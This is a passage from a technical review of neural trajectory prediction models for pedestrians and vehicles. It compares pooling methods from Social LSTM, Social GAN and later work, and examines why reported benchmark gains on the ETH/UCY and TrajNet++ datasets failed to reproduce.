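Social GAN, from 2018, pools information from every other person instead of using a neighbour grid. For person $i$, it joins each other person's position relative to $i$ to that person's hidden state and passes both through a small network. It then keeps the largest value at each place in the resulting vectors. If three neighbours have the vectors (0.9, −0.2), (−0.5, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.4), the pooled vector is (0.9, 0.6). Unlike in Social LSTM's sum, values with opposite signs can't cancel. But the third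 neighbour contributes nothing to the pooled vector, which also doesn't show which neighbour supplied each number.

Social GAN pools once, at the end of the observed track, rather than at every step as Social LSTM does. A second LSTM, the decoder, then produces the forecast. This saves time. *Social GAN* reports 0.15 seconds for a 12-step forecast, against 2.61 seconds for Social LSTM. But the decoder gets no new information about the neighbours as they move. Kothari and Alahi (2022), in *Safety-compliant Generative Adversarial Networks for Human Trajectory Forecasting*, argue that a model needs to pool at every step to keep its predicted paths from colliding.

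The training is also different. Social GAN outputs coordinates directly, without a Gaussian, and it varies its forecasts by adding random noise to the decoder's starting state. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish recorded trajectories from generated ones, and the forecasting network learns to fool it. A further term, the variety loss, compares $k$ generated trajectories with the true one and counts only the closest:

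$$L_{variety} = \min_k \lVert Y_i - \hat{Y}_i^{(k)}\rVert_2 .$$

This uses best-of-K scoring as a training target. With $k = 20$, only the best path contributes to this term, so only the discriminator can penalise the other 19. Kothari and Alahi found that a simple predictor with evenly spaced paths matched the leading models on best-of-20 errors. Social GAN also produces only samples, so testing its NLL reveals little about Social LSTM's Gaussians.

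Pooling didn't lower Social GAN's distance errors. The best-of-20 ADE over the five ETH and UCY scenes was 0.58 metres without pooling and 0.61 with it. The evidence for pooling is mainly plotted examples, including four constructed encounters in which the version with pooling predicted more plausible ways for people to avoid each other.

Social GAN uses relative positions, so a new map's choice of coordinate origin doesn't affect it. But it takes the maximum over everyone in the scene, so the pooled values tend to rise with the number of people, and a network trained on sparse scenes may receive pooled vectors outside its training range in a dense one. Kothari and colleagues also warn that a model that includes distant pedestrians can learn spurious correlations.

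### Directional pooling

In their directional pooling, Kothari and colleagues kept Social LSTM's grid but filled each cell with the neighbour's velocity relative to person $i$ instead of a hidden state. Suppose a pedestrian is walking at 1.25 metres per second and someone is 2 metres ahead. The occupancy map is the same whichever way that person is walking, but the relative velocity differs. If both walk the same way at the same speed, the relative velocity is zero and the pedestrian can simply follow. If the other person is approaching at the same speed, it is 2.5 metres per second towards the pedestrian, who has to move aside.

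Storing two numbers per cell instead of 128 reduces a 16 by 16 grid from 32,768 numbers to 512. The model still outputs a Gaussian and trains by minimizing negative log-likelihood, but it predicts the next velocity rather than the next position.

The table extends Kothari and colleagues' comparison in simulated crowds to directional pooling and three other methods. The last two columns show how often the main pedestrian's predicted path collided with the neighbours' predicted paths and with their true paths.

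| Pooling method | ADE / FDE (m) | Collisions, predicted paths | Collisions, true paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social pooling | 0.24 / 0.50 | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| Directional pooling | 0.24 / 0.49 | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| Maximum of hidden states, as in Social GAN | 0.27 / 0.52 | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| Attention over hidden states | 0.26 / 0.52 | 3.7% | 5.4% |
| Four nearest neighbours, kept separate | 0.24 / 0.48 | 0.6% | 5.3% |

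Directional pooling performed as well as social pooling with 1/64 of the input, so in these crowds the hidden states added little beyond the neighbours' current velocities. Real pedestrians may give subtler cues than simulated ones, so this result might not hold for them. The last method in the table concatenates the relative positions and velocities of four neighbours, instead of summing them, and passes them through another LSTM. It made the predicted paths much more consistent with each other, but no safer relative to the paths people actually took.

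Velocity inputs stop the network from linking movement patterns to particular coordinates, but it can still learn the usual direction of travel in its training scenes.

### Convolutional social pooling for vehicles

Deo and Trivedi (2018), in *Convolutional Social Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, applied the neighbour grid to motorway traffic. Their grid has 3 columns, one per lane, with the predicted vehicle in the middle lane, and 13 rows, each 15 feet (4.6 metres) long, about one car length. An LSTM reads three seconds of each vehicle's track, and its final state, a vector of 64 numbers, goes into that vehicle's grid cell.

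Social LSTM's next layer has separate weights for every cell. If no training example has a vehicle in a certain cell, the weights for that cell receive no useful training, even if vehicles often appear in neighboring cells. Deo and Trivedi instead use convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights across the whole grid, so what the network learns from one cell also applies to the others. A max-pooling layer after the convolutions makes small shifts in position matter less.

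They tested this by removing every training case with a vehicle at an odd position in the middle lane and every test case with one at an even position. The test arrangements therefore resembled the training arrangements but never matched them. With Social LSTM's type of layer, the error rose almost to that of an LSTM without neighbour information. The convolutional version's error rose less. The result is therefore directly relevant to Social LSTM, although real data would rarely have such regular gaps.

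The output is a mixture of six distributions, one for each manoeuvre. The vehicle can keep its lane, move left or move right, and in each case it can drive normally or brake. Braking means that its average speed over the next five seconds is below 80% of its current speed. With $X$ for the observed tracks, $Y$ for the future path and $m_i$ for a manoeuvre, the forecast is

$$P(Y\mid X) = \sum_{i=1}^{6} P(m_i\mid X)\,P_\Theta(Y\mid m_i, X).$$

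Here $\Theta$ stands for the parameters of a bivariate Gaussian at each future step. Two possible lane changes can therefore have separate peaks, which a single Gaussian can't represent. Each recording shows only one manoeuvre, $m_{true}$, and the loss uses only the corresponding part of the mixture:

$$L = -\log P(m_{true}\mid X) - \log P_\Theta(Y\mid m_{true}, X).$$

The first term adds 1.61 to the loss if the model gave the true manoeuvre a probability of 0.2, and 0.22 if it gave a probability of 0.8. The second term is the negative log-likelihood of the path, as in Social LSTM.

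The table gives results for predictions five seconds ahead on two motorways in the NGSIM dataset, US-101 and I-80. RMSE is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Model | RMSE (m) | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 6.68 | 7.76 |
| LSTM without neighbours | 6.27 | 4.99 |
| Social LSTM's pooling | 4.55 | 4.54 |
| Convolutional pooling | 4.37 | 4.51 |
| Convolutional pooling with manoeuvres | 4.52 | 4.22 |

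Neighbour information helped far more here than convolution did. Adding manoeuvres improved the NLL but slightly worsened the RMSE, which Deo and Trivedi calculated from the most probable manoeuvre alone. If that manoeuvre is wrong, the whole path counts as an error, while a single Gaussian can limit its error by placing its mean between two lanes.

The test set was a quarter of the trajectories from the same two motorways, so these results don't show how well the model works on new roads. The design should handle bends if another system detects the lanes, because the y axis follows the direction of the motorway. Junctions are harder because the six manoeuvres don't include turning onto another road, and a grid of three parallel lanes has no suitable place for crossing traffic.

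### Distances to marked objects

The simplest way to add a map is to mark the places that matter. Bartoli, Lisanti and colleagues (2017), in *Context-Aware Trajectory Prediction in Crowded Spaces*, chose static points by hand, such as exits or artworks, and gave Social LSTM each person's distance to every point. For person $i$ at $(x_i, y_i)$ and object $k$ at $(p_x^k, p_y^k)$, the input is

$$C_i(k) = \sqrt{(x_i - p_x^k)^2 + (y_i - p_y^k)^2}.$$

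The network's inputs are the distances to 11 points marked on the Zara street, mostly near entrances and exits, and each input has its own learned weights. The model therefore needs retraining for every map. A new place with 14 points has too many inputs for the network. A new place with 11 points fits, but the third input might now be the distance to a bench instead of a shop door, and the network would treat the bench as a door.

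Distances to three points that don't lie on one line also determine a person's exact position. The network can therefore use the extra inputs as a second set of coordinates and learn how people usually move on a particular street without learning anything general about doors.

When Bartoli and colleagues added the distances to objects to Social LSTM, its ADE on Zara fell from 1.34 to 1.22 metres. In a museum hall, where they recorded 57 visitors, it fell from 1.10 to 1.06 metres, but an LSTM that used neither neighbours nor objects did better, at 1.00 metres. They trained on one Zara recording and tested on the other, and they split the museum data into five sequences from the same hall. Every test used a map the network had seen in training, so the gains can't show whether it learned anything that transfers to new maps.

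### Ground types and past crossings

*Social and Scene-Aware Trajectory Prediction in Crowded Spaces* (Lisotto, Coscia and Ballan, 2019) extends Social LSTM with two kinds of map. The semantic map divides the ground into seven classes: grass, building, obstacle, bench, car, road and sidewalk. The model places a grid around each person and records the share of each class in every cell. A cell on the kerb might contain 0.5 for road and 0.5 for sidewalk. The navigation map records how often people have crossed each patch of ground, with the counts smoothed so that neighbouring patches don't differ too sharply.

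The weights learned for a semantic class such as sidewalk can still be useful in a new scene once someone has labelled the image, because the class means the same thing everywhere. Classes that were rare in training will have poorly trained weights. The navigation map, however, is empty until someone has recorded people walking through the new scene.

Lisotto and colleagues trained on four ETH and UCY scenes and tested on the fifth. The average FDE was 2.20 metres for Social LSTM, 1.99 with the semantic map, 2.01 with the navigation map and 1.81 with both. They don't specify which footage supplied the navigation map for the held-out scene. The semantic map gives cleaner evidence because the navigation map would have contained information about the paths being predicted if that footage included the test trajectories.

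The semantic map had mixed results, lowering the ADE on Hotel from 0.31 to 0.24 metres but raising it on Zara 2 from 0.25 to 0.31. The absolute values also look odd, because Social LSTM's average FDE is 5.5 times its ADE, whereas an error that grows steadily over 12 steps ends at about 1.8 times its average. The results are therefore safer to compare within the study than with other papers.

Both versions keep Social LSTM's absolute coordinates as input. The semantic map adds information that can transfer to a new scene, but the network can still learn patterns tied to the coordinates of the training scenes.

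### Scene-LSTM and its "unseen" videos

*Scene-LSTM* (Manh and Alaghband, 2018) divides each video image into 8 by 8 cells and assigns an LSTM state to each cell. When a person walks through a cell, its LSTM receives the person's hidden state and their location within the cell, so it can store how people usually move there. Filters then select which of this stored information affects the person's forecast. One version uses the stored information only in cells where some training paths were curved.

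The cell memories start at zero and training fills them, so a new map affects this model more directly than any other in this section. A cell beside a shop door in one video may cover a tree in another, and the memory learned from the first video doesn't apply to the second. On a new map, the model can start with empty or misleading memories, but it can't have the right ones until it has processed footage of that place.

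To solve this, Manh and Alaghband trained their model on footage from the test scene. They first trained on four of the five ETH and UCY videos, then on the first half of the fifth, which they call "unseen", and tested on the second half. For the Hotel video, which lasts about 12 minutes, this provides roughly 6 minutes of local footage. The 2018 version also updates the cell memories from the observed tracks during testing. The results apply to forecasting in a place where a camera has already been running, which is realistic for fixed surveillance cameras but not for a car on a new street.

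They also varied the amount of local footage. Going from none to half of the video reduced the average error by 89% in the version that uses every cell, and by 68% in the version that uses only cells with curved paths. The final errors were 0.08 and 0.07, in image coordinates scaled to run from −1 to 1. These figures imply errors of about 0.7 and 0.2 without local footage. A linear model had an error of 0.22, so in a new scene the first version's error was about three times the linear model's, and the second version was no better than the linear model. Zara 1 and Zara 2 needed little local footage because they share a layout, so the model had already trained on that street.

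Huynh and Alaghband (2019) revised their model in *Trajectory Prediction by Coupling Scene-LSTM with Human Movement LSTM*. They again trained on half of each test video, and they applied the same procedure to the competing models. They kept the cell memories fixed during testing and reported errors in metres.

| Model | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.78 | 3.19 |
| LSTM | 1.74 | 3.17 |
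| Social LSTM | 2.13 | 3.95 |
| Social GAN, one forecast, no pooling | 0.79 | 1.65 |
| Scene-LSTM | 0.56 | 1.15 |

Scene-LSTM's lead is less impressive than it looks because the baselines in this table seem to have been weak. Schöller and colleagues measured an ADE of only 0.39 metres for the constant velocity model, which uses no footage. The comparison is rough, since they tested on whole videos and prepared the data differently.

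Much of the gain over Social LSTM can be explained by a change of input rather than by the scene memory. Huynh and Alaghband tested their pedestrian LSTM without the memory, first with absolute coordinates and then with the offset from the previous position. On curved paths, the average error was 2.72 metres with absolute coordinates, about the same as Social LSTM's 2.73, and 1.11 metres with offsets. Adding the memory and all its filters lowered it only to 1.00 metres.

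Huynh and Alaghband also present results on the Town Center, PETS09 and Grand Central videos as tests of generalisation. But they trained on half of each of these videos too, so the ADEs of 0.06 to 0.11 metres don't measure performance in a new place either.

### The standing of recurrent pooling models in 2026

Transformer predictors that read vector maps lead the vehicle benchmarks in 2026. A vector map stores lanes and road edges as lists of points instead of an image. A Transformer is a neural network built around attention, which compares every item in a set with every other and takes a weighted average:

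$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The rows of $Q$ (queries), $K$ (keys) and $V$ (values) are learned vectors, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Multiplying a query by the keys gives a score for each item, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If three neighbours have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The items can also be lane segments, so the same operation can relate a car to other cars and to the road.

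The change was gradual and began before vector maps became standard in vehicle prediction. Several recurrent models already used attention to pool information about neighbouring agents. Kothari and colleagues show that this kind of pooling matches a graph neural network, in which agents are nodes and their interactions are links. They place STAR, a pedestrian model with a Transformer in place of the LSTM, in the same family. Kothari and Alahi's 2022 model has a Transformer discriminator, but its forecasting network still uses LSTMs and outputs Gaussians.

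The next table compares Social LSTM with a typical Transformer predictor for vehicles. Transformer predictors differ, especially in whether they predict the whole path at once or step by step.

| Part | Social LSTM | Typical vehicle Transformer | How far tests on the Transformer bear on Social LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent history | recent positions, in an LSTM | recent positions and often speed and heading, with attention | Both depend on the track, so errors in it can mislead both, though not equally |
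| Interaction | sum of hidden states in a grid | attention weights | Both learn from other agents, but only Social LSTM has problems with cell borders and cancellation |
| Map | none | lanes and road edges | A failure to read a new map has no counterpart in Social LSTM |
| Output | one Gaussian per step | several paths with probabilities | Both can state too much confidence, but only Social LSTM is limited to one peak per step |
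| Loss | NLL | often NLL for the closest path, plus a term for its probability | Both fit the stated spread to errors on the training data |
| Forecast | one step at a time | often the whole path at once | Social LSTM's growing rollout errors may have no equivalent |

The right-hand model's loss closely resembles Deo and Trivedi's, except that the network learns its own alternatives instead of using six fixed manoeuvres.

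The map row matters most for tests on new roads. If a Transformer leaves the road at an unfamiliar bend, it has failed to use information that Social LSTM never receives. If it follows the bend, the map may be the reason, and Social LSTM would have only the past track and the neighbours to predict from. Tests with noisy tracks allow a closer comparison because both kinds of model depend on recent positions, though a map can still help a Transformer recover the likely path.

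## Benchmark tests on scenes left out of training

The paper that introduced Social LSTM tested it on unfamiliar scenes and reported that pooling cut the average error by more than a third. Researchers who repeated the test found a much smaller gain or none. The disagreement matters because this benchmark is the main evidence that what the network learns about people in one place is useful in another.

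### The original test

Alahi and colleagues ran a leave-one-scene-out test, training each neural model on four of the five ETH and UCY scenes and testing it on the fifth, for every scene in turn. Besides a plain LSTM without pooling and O-LSTM, the comparison included four older methods:

- The linear model uses a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, to extend the recent movement.
- Linear trajectory avoidance (LTA) is a social force model reduced to collision avoidance.
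- The fuller social force model also considers walking groups and likely destinations.
- The iterative Gaussian process (IGP) is a statistical model that receives each person's true destination, which the other methods have to do without.

The table gives the ADE for each test scene, then the averages, all in metres as published.

| Test scene | Social LSTM | O-LSTM | Plain LSTM | Linear | LTA | Social force | IGP |
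|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Hotel | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Zara 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Zara 2 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Univ | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Average ADE | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Average FDE | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

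Social LSTM's average ADE was 39% lower than the plain LSTM's, but O-LSTM, which only counts the people in each grid cell, achieved nearly all of that gain. Pooling hidden states instead of counts reduced the error on Zara 2 and Univ, but made no difference or slightly increased it elsewhere. The hand-written social force model had a higher average ADE than Social LSTM but about the same average FDE, and on ETH it had lower errors on both measures.

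Alahi and colleagues attribute the differences between scenes to crowd density. They argue that people in the crowded UCY scenes (Zara 1, Zara 2 and Univ) mostly leave a straight path because of other people, so modeling interactions helps more there. In the sparser ETH and Hotel scenes, people's destinations matter more. The gains over the plain LSTM fit this account, at 17% on ETH, 27% on Hotel, and 48% to 51% on the three UCY scenes.

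Crowd density explains Social LSTM's gain better than it explains the model's error. ETH and Hotel are the two sparse scenes, but the model's ADE was 0.50 metres on ETH and 0.11 metres on Hotel. People in ETH move 2.6 times as far per time step, so prediction errors there can be larger at any crowd density.

The paper also reports the average error on curved stretches of path alone, which was 0.15 metres for Social LSTM, 0.24 for the plain LSTM and 0.62 for the linear model. Alahi and colleagues introduced this measure because they expected most errors to occur in turns. For the three LSTM models, however, the error on curved stretches was lower than the overall error, which the paper doesn't explain.

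### The re-run in *Social GAN*

Three of the original authors, Alahi, Li Fei-Fei and Silvio Savarese, also worked on *Social GAN*, which repeated the leave-one-scene-out test two years later. The next table gives ADE and FDE in metres for the same 12-step forecasts, with the original Social LSTM figures in the last column.

| Test scene | Linear | Plain LSTM | Social LSTM | Social LSTM, original paper |
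|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 1.33 / 2.94 | 1.09 / 2.41 | 1.09 / 2.35 | 0.50 / 1.07 |
| Hotel | 0.39 / 0.72 | 0.86 / 1.91 | 0.79 / 1.76 | 0.11 / 0.23 |
| Zara 1 | 0.62 / 1.21 | 0.41 / 0.88 | 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.22 / 0.48 |
| Zara 2 | 0.77 / 1.48 | 0.52 / 1.11 | 0.56 / 1.17 | 0.25 / 0.50 |
| Univ | 0.82 / 1.59 | 0.61 / 1.31 | 0.67 / 1.40 | 0.27 / 0.77 |
| Average | 0.79 / 1.59 | 0.70 / 1.52 | 0.72 / 1.54 | 0.27 / 0.61 |

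Pooling no longer helped on average, and Social LSTM's ADE was 2.7 times the original figure. The biggest change was on Hotel, originally Social LSTM's best scene, where its error was now twice that of linear extrapolation. The linear model's ADE on Hotel was 0.39 metres in both papers, so a general change in the data or units is unlikely to explain the change there.

*Social GAN* acknowledges failing to reproduce the earlier results despite best efforts. It suggests that its reimplementation may have performed worse because it used no synthetic data, whereas the original model was first trained on synthetic data and then fine-tuned on real recordings.

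### A re-run with corrected data

In *SR-LSTM*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2019) tested how much data preparation matters by keeping a plain LSTM fixed and changing its input in three steps. They first replaced offsets from the previous position with positions measured from the last observed point, then corrected the timing of the ETH recording, and finally rotated the training scenes by random angles.

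| Preparation of the data | Average ADE / FDE (m) | ADE on ETH (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Offsets from the previous position | 0.76 / 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Positions relative to the last observed one | 0.63 / 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Same, with corrected ETH timing | 0.55 / 1.21 | 0.84 |
| Same, with random rotation as well | 0.53 / 1.16 | 0.83 |

These changes lowered the ADE by 0.23 metres, more than the 0.17 metres that Alahi and colleagues attributed to pooling.

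The timing problem arises because the ETH video runs faster than real life. According to Zhang and colleagues, six frames of it correspond to 0.4 seconds, but *Social GAN* used ten for each step. Ten frames would last about 0.67 seconds, so a pedestrian walking at 1.25 metres per second would move 0.83 metres per step instead of 0.5. The 12-step forecast would cover 8 seconds instead of 4.8. *How many Observations are Enough?* (2022) repeats the finding and the correction, but it relies on Zhang and colleagues and does not check the video separately.

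Correcting the timing also reduced the error on other scenes. On Zara 1, for example, the ADE fell from 0.58 to 0.43 metres. ETH is part of the training data whenever the model is tested on another scene, so its exaggerated speeds affect those forecasts.

Zhang and colleagues retrained Social LSTM on the corrected data. Its average ADE was 0.51 metres with a square neighbour grid 4 metres wide and 0.53 metres with one 20 metres wide. The plain LSTM also averaged 0.53 metres, so pooling reduced the error by at most 0.02 metres.

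That small gain came from the sparse scenes. With the smaller grid, the ADE fell from 0.83 to 0.70 metres on ETH and from 0.41 to 0.37 on Hotel. It stayed at 0.49 on Zara 1 and rose slightly on Zara 2 and Univ. The re-run in *Social GAN* shows a similar pattern, with a lower error on Hotel, no change on ETH and higher errors in all three UCY scenes. Both results are evidence against the claim that pooling helps most in dense crowds. One possible reason is that a network tested on Univ has trained mainly on sparser scenes, so the sums in its grid can be larger than any that occurred in training. But the differences are only a few centimetres in most scenes, and random variation between training runs could account for some of them.

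### TrajNet++

A model of interactions can do little to lower the average error if most people in a test walk straight ahead. *An Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Approaches and Notes on the TrajNet Benchmark* (2018) found that a recurrent network with a few small changes matched more elaborate models on TrajNet, an earlier collection of pedestrian scenes. Kothari and colleagues note that four of the five best methods on TrajNet did not model interactions. They designed TrajNet++ to contain more cases in which people affect each other.

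TrajNet++ sorts each case by how one main pedestrian moves. The last column gives the number of cases in the three real test recordings.

| Type | Rule | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Static | moves less than 1 metre in total | 104 |
| Linear | a Kalman filter predicts the endpoint to within 0.5 metres | 715 |
| Leader and follower | follows someone moving the same way for over 2 seconds | 384 |
| Collision avoidance | meets someone head-on | 480 |
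| Group | has someone alongside throughout, at 1 metre or less on average | 645 |
| Other interaction | has someone ahead within 5 metres at some point | 551 |
| No interaction | none of the above | 651 |

The four interaction types overlap and together cover 1,676 distinct cases. The rules are geometric, so they can't establish that one person reacted to another. For example, someone who turns towards a shop while another pedestrian happens to be 4 metres ahead counts as interacting.

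The test recordings are ETH, Zara 2 and a university scene from UCY, none of which appears in the training set. But the training set includes two other recordings of the Zara street, and Zara 2 supplies 56% of the interacting test cases. About 94% of the real training cases come from train stations, so the mix of places also differs greatly from the original test.

Besides distance errors, TrajNet++ measures how often a person's predicted path collides with the neighbours' predicted paths and, separately, with their true paths. Kothari and colleagues don't state how close two people must be to count as colliding, so the collision rates are useful only for comparisons within the study.

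The table shows results for the interacting cases in real recordings. The neural models' collision rates are averaged over five training runs. ORCA is a hand-written method in which each walker chooses a velocity that avoids the others.

| Method | ADE / FDE (m) | Collisions, predicted paths | Collisions, true paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 0.87 / 1.69 | 16.2% | 22.1% |
| ORCA | 0.68 / 1.40 | 0.0% | 15.0% |
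| Social force | 0.89 / 1.53 | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Plain LSTM | 0.60 / 1.30 | 13.6% | 14.8% |
| Occupancy map | 0.58 / 1.24 | 9.1% | 15.1% |
| Social pooling | 0.53 / 1.14 | 6.7% | 13.5% |
| Directional pooling | 0.56 / 1.22 | 5.4% | 13.0% |
| Maximum of hidden states | 0.57 / 1.24 | 12.6% | 14.6% |

Among the re-runs, this is the best result for Social LSTM's pooling, but it isn't independent, because Alahi worked on both papers. Social pooling had the lowest ADE of any method in the comparison, including three submitted by other teams, and improved on the plain LSTM by 12%. The two networks were otherwise identical, so the comparison isolates the effect of pooling better than the original did. The 12% gain is still much smaller than 39%, even though Kothari and colleagues chose cases in which interactions should matter.

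### Fewer predicted collisions

Distance errors do not always reflect the benefit of pooling. If two people approach each other and the model predicts that both will step to their right, but both step to their left, the forecast is still sensible and free of collisions. Yet its distance error may be higher than that of a forecast in which they walk straight through each other.

In the TrajNet++ results, social pooling halved the rate of collisions between predicted paths, from 13.6% to 6.7%. The rates varied by only 0.2 percentage points between training runs, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Directional pooling had even fewer collisions despite a higher ADE, while taking the maximum of hidden states lowered the ADE but barely changed the collision rate. Measuring only distance would therefore miss much of the difference between these methods.

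Kothari and colleagues nevertheless conclude that social pooling fails to learn to avoid such collisions. That seems too harsh for a method that prevented half of them. Their other evidence comes from tracing which neighbours most influenced each prediction in two real scenes. In the first, directional pooling gave most weight to a distant person on a collision course, while social pooling continued to give most weight to someone nearer. In the second, social pooling predicted that the main pedestrian would walk between two people, which the researchers consider unnatural. These scenes illustrate a weakness but don't show how common it is.

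Social pooling helped less when predictions were checked against the neighbours' true paths. The main pedestrian's predicted path collided with one of these in 13.5% of cases, down from 14.8% with the plain LSTM. ORCA's rate was 15.0%, even though its predicted paths never collided with each other, a condition Kothari and colleagues imposed when they fitted it to the data. Preventing collisions between predicted paths makes a simulated crowd look more realistic, but a self-driving car needs accurate predictions of where people will be.

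### Why the results disagree

The studies differ even more in their error levels than in the effect of pooling. The table compares the average ADE in metres with and without social pooling.

| Study | Plain LSTM | Social LSTM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alahi and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.27 | −39% |
| *Social GAN* | 0.70 | 0.72 | +3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, smaller grid | 0.53 | 0.51 | −4% |
| Kothari and colleagues, interacting cases | 0.60 | 0.53 | −12% |

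Huynh and Alaghband's comparison, which trained on part of each test video, also put Social LSTM behind the plain LSTM.

Zhang and colleagues documented the effects of data preparation and frame timing, which could each explain why error levels differ between papers. These effects don't easily explain the lost gain from pooling, because within each study the models with and without pooling should have received the same data. Alahi and colleagues say they used the same training and testing procedure for their baselines, but they don't say how many frames of the ETH video they counted as 0.4 seconds.

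Sources conflict on whether the original Social LSTM was pre-trained on synthetic data. *Social GAN*, which shares three authors with the original paper, states that it was. But the original paper mentions synthetic data only for choosing settings such as the learning rate. Pre-training could plausibly help the pooling layer, which has many weights and few real encounters to learn from. None of these studies tested this directly by training Social LSTM with and without the synthetic scenes.

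Implementations certainly differ, though the effect of those differences is harder to measure. The original paper leaves the size of the grid unclear, and Zhang and colleagues interpreted its value of 32 as image pixels. *Context-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2017), an earlier version of the museum study by Bartoli and colleagues, used the published settings, including the 8 by 8 pooling window. Its Social LSTM had an ADE of 1.34 metres on Zara, more than five times the original figures, but was trained on only one other Zara recording instead of four scenes.

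The choice of training loss, which many papers barely mention, may matter more. Kothari and colleagues compared directional pooling trained on everyone's errors, as is usual, with the same model trained only on the main pedestrian's. Training on everyone's errors raised the ADE in real scenes from 0.56 to 0.59 metres and the share of predicted paths that collided from 5.4% to 7.4%. In simulated crowds, it raised the collision rate from 2.2% to 11.9%. The usual loss can therefore hide most of the benefit of pooling.

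The ADE in the original paper may be an average of squared distances, which would exaggerate the relative gain from pooling. The square root of 0.27 is only 22% lower than that of 0.44. But the paper's FDE is an ordinary distance, and pooling lowered it by 38%, so squaring can't explain the whole result.

The original results might also cover 8-step forecasts (3.2 seconds) instead of the reported 12 steps (4.8 seconds). *Social GAN* gives the linear model an average ADE of 0.54 metres and an FDE of 0.98 metres at 8 steps, almost the same as the original paper's 0.53 and 0.97 for 12 steps. The figures for individual scenes are close too, but the two papers used different linear models, so the match may be a coincidence. The re-run didn't reproduce Social LSTM's gain at 8 steps either, with an ADE of 0.45 metres against 0.43 for the plain LSTM.

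None of these explanations alone accounts for the original gain. The re-runs suggest that pooling has a small effect on distance errors and can raise or lower them, depending on the data and the training. The original 39% gain is a poor guide to how the model will perform in a new place.

### Papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use the leave-one-scene-out test, but mostly with Social LSTM as an old baseline. *Seeing Beyond the Next Step* (2026) copies its Social LSTM figures for this test from *Social GAN*, so they add no new evidence. For Trajectron++, a later recurrent model, it uses figures published after other researchers corrected an error in the original evaluation code. *Learn to Quantify Social Interaction with Constraints for Pedestrian Walking* (2026) reports that Social LSTM performs about as well as a plain LSTM. This agrees with the re-runs in *Social GAN* and by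 Zhang and colleagues, but it may not be independent confirmation, because papers often copy baseline results from one another.

*Continuous Locomotive Crowd Behavior Generation* (2025) relabelled the ETH and UCY datasets because some tracks were broken into pieces or had parts missing. Such gaps could especially affect pooling, since a person whose track is missing is absent from everyone else's grid. Results on the relabelled data may not be comparable with older results.

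The much lower errors of newer models are not directly comparable with Social LSTM's either. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) rescored SingularTrajectory, a recent model that produces many candidate paths. On ETH, the best of SingularTrajectory's 20 candidates had an ADE of 0.35 metres, but the average over all 20 was 1.47 metres. The re-run Social LSTM's single forecast had an ADE of 1.09 metres on the same scene.

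### How new the held-out scenes are

Zara 1 and Zara 2 show the same street, so when one is the test scene, the network has already learned from the other how people move there. Only ETH, Hotel and Univ test the network in a new place.

In the *Social GAN* re-run, the networks beat linear extrapolation on average only on the Zara scenes, which show a street they had trained on. The average ADE there was 0.52 metres for Social LSTM, 0.47 for the plain LSTM and 0.70 for linear extrapolation. On the other three scenes, all three methods averaged 0.85 metres. The networks beat the linear model on ETH and Univ, but their larger errors on Hotel cancelled that advantage, and three scenes are too few for a firm conclusion. In the original results, Social LSTM was well ahead of the linear model in both groups.

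Random rotation had a similarly uneven effect in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. It lowered the plain LSTM's ADE from 0.45 to 0.41 metres on Hotel and from 0.63 to 0.56 on Univ, but raised it from 0.43 to 0.49 on Zara 1. Rotation prevents a network from learning the usual direction of travel, which should help when people in the test scene walk in a different direction and hurt when the training set includes the same street. The results fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because the place, the crowd and the walking speed all change at once in the test.

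The benchmark therefore measures transfer between a few similar walkways. All five scenes show pedestrians on open ground, without lanes, junctions or traffic rules. Pedestrians can also turn or stop within a step, unlike cars at speed. A low error on Hotel or Univ is no evidence that a model trained on one road network would predict traffic on another.

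## Controlled experiments on what a network absorbs from its training scenes

A controlled experiment changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed, which a leave-one-scene-out test can't do. Schöller and colleagues ran several such experiments to explain why the constant velocity model, which repeats the last observed displacement, surprisingly beat the neural networks they compared it with.

### The constant velocity comparison

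Schöller and colleagues compared the constant velocity model with several models that learn from data, training on four scenes and testing on the fifth:

- The plain LSTM had three layers of 128 units, read absolute positions one at a time and used teacher forcing during training.
- The feed-forward network took all eight positions at once, passed them through layers of 60 and 30 units and output the twelve future displacements together.
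- RED has a recurrent encoder, which reads the track, and a feed-forward decoder, which outputs the path.

The table gives the ADE in metres. The SR-LSTM figures come from that model's own paper.

| Test scene | Constant velocity | Linear regression | Feed-forward | Plain LSTM | RED | SR-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Hotel | 0.27 | 0.39 | 1.59 | 2.91 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
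| Zara 1 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Zara 2 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Univ | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Social LSTM isn't in this comparison. The plain LSTM is its closest relative here, but it has no pooling.

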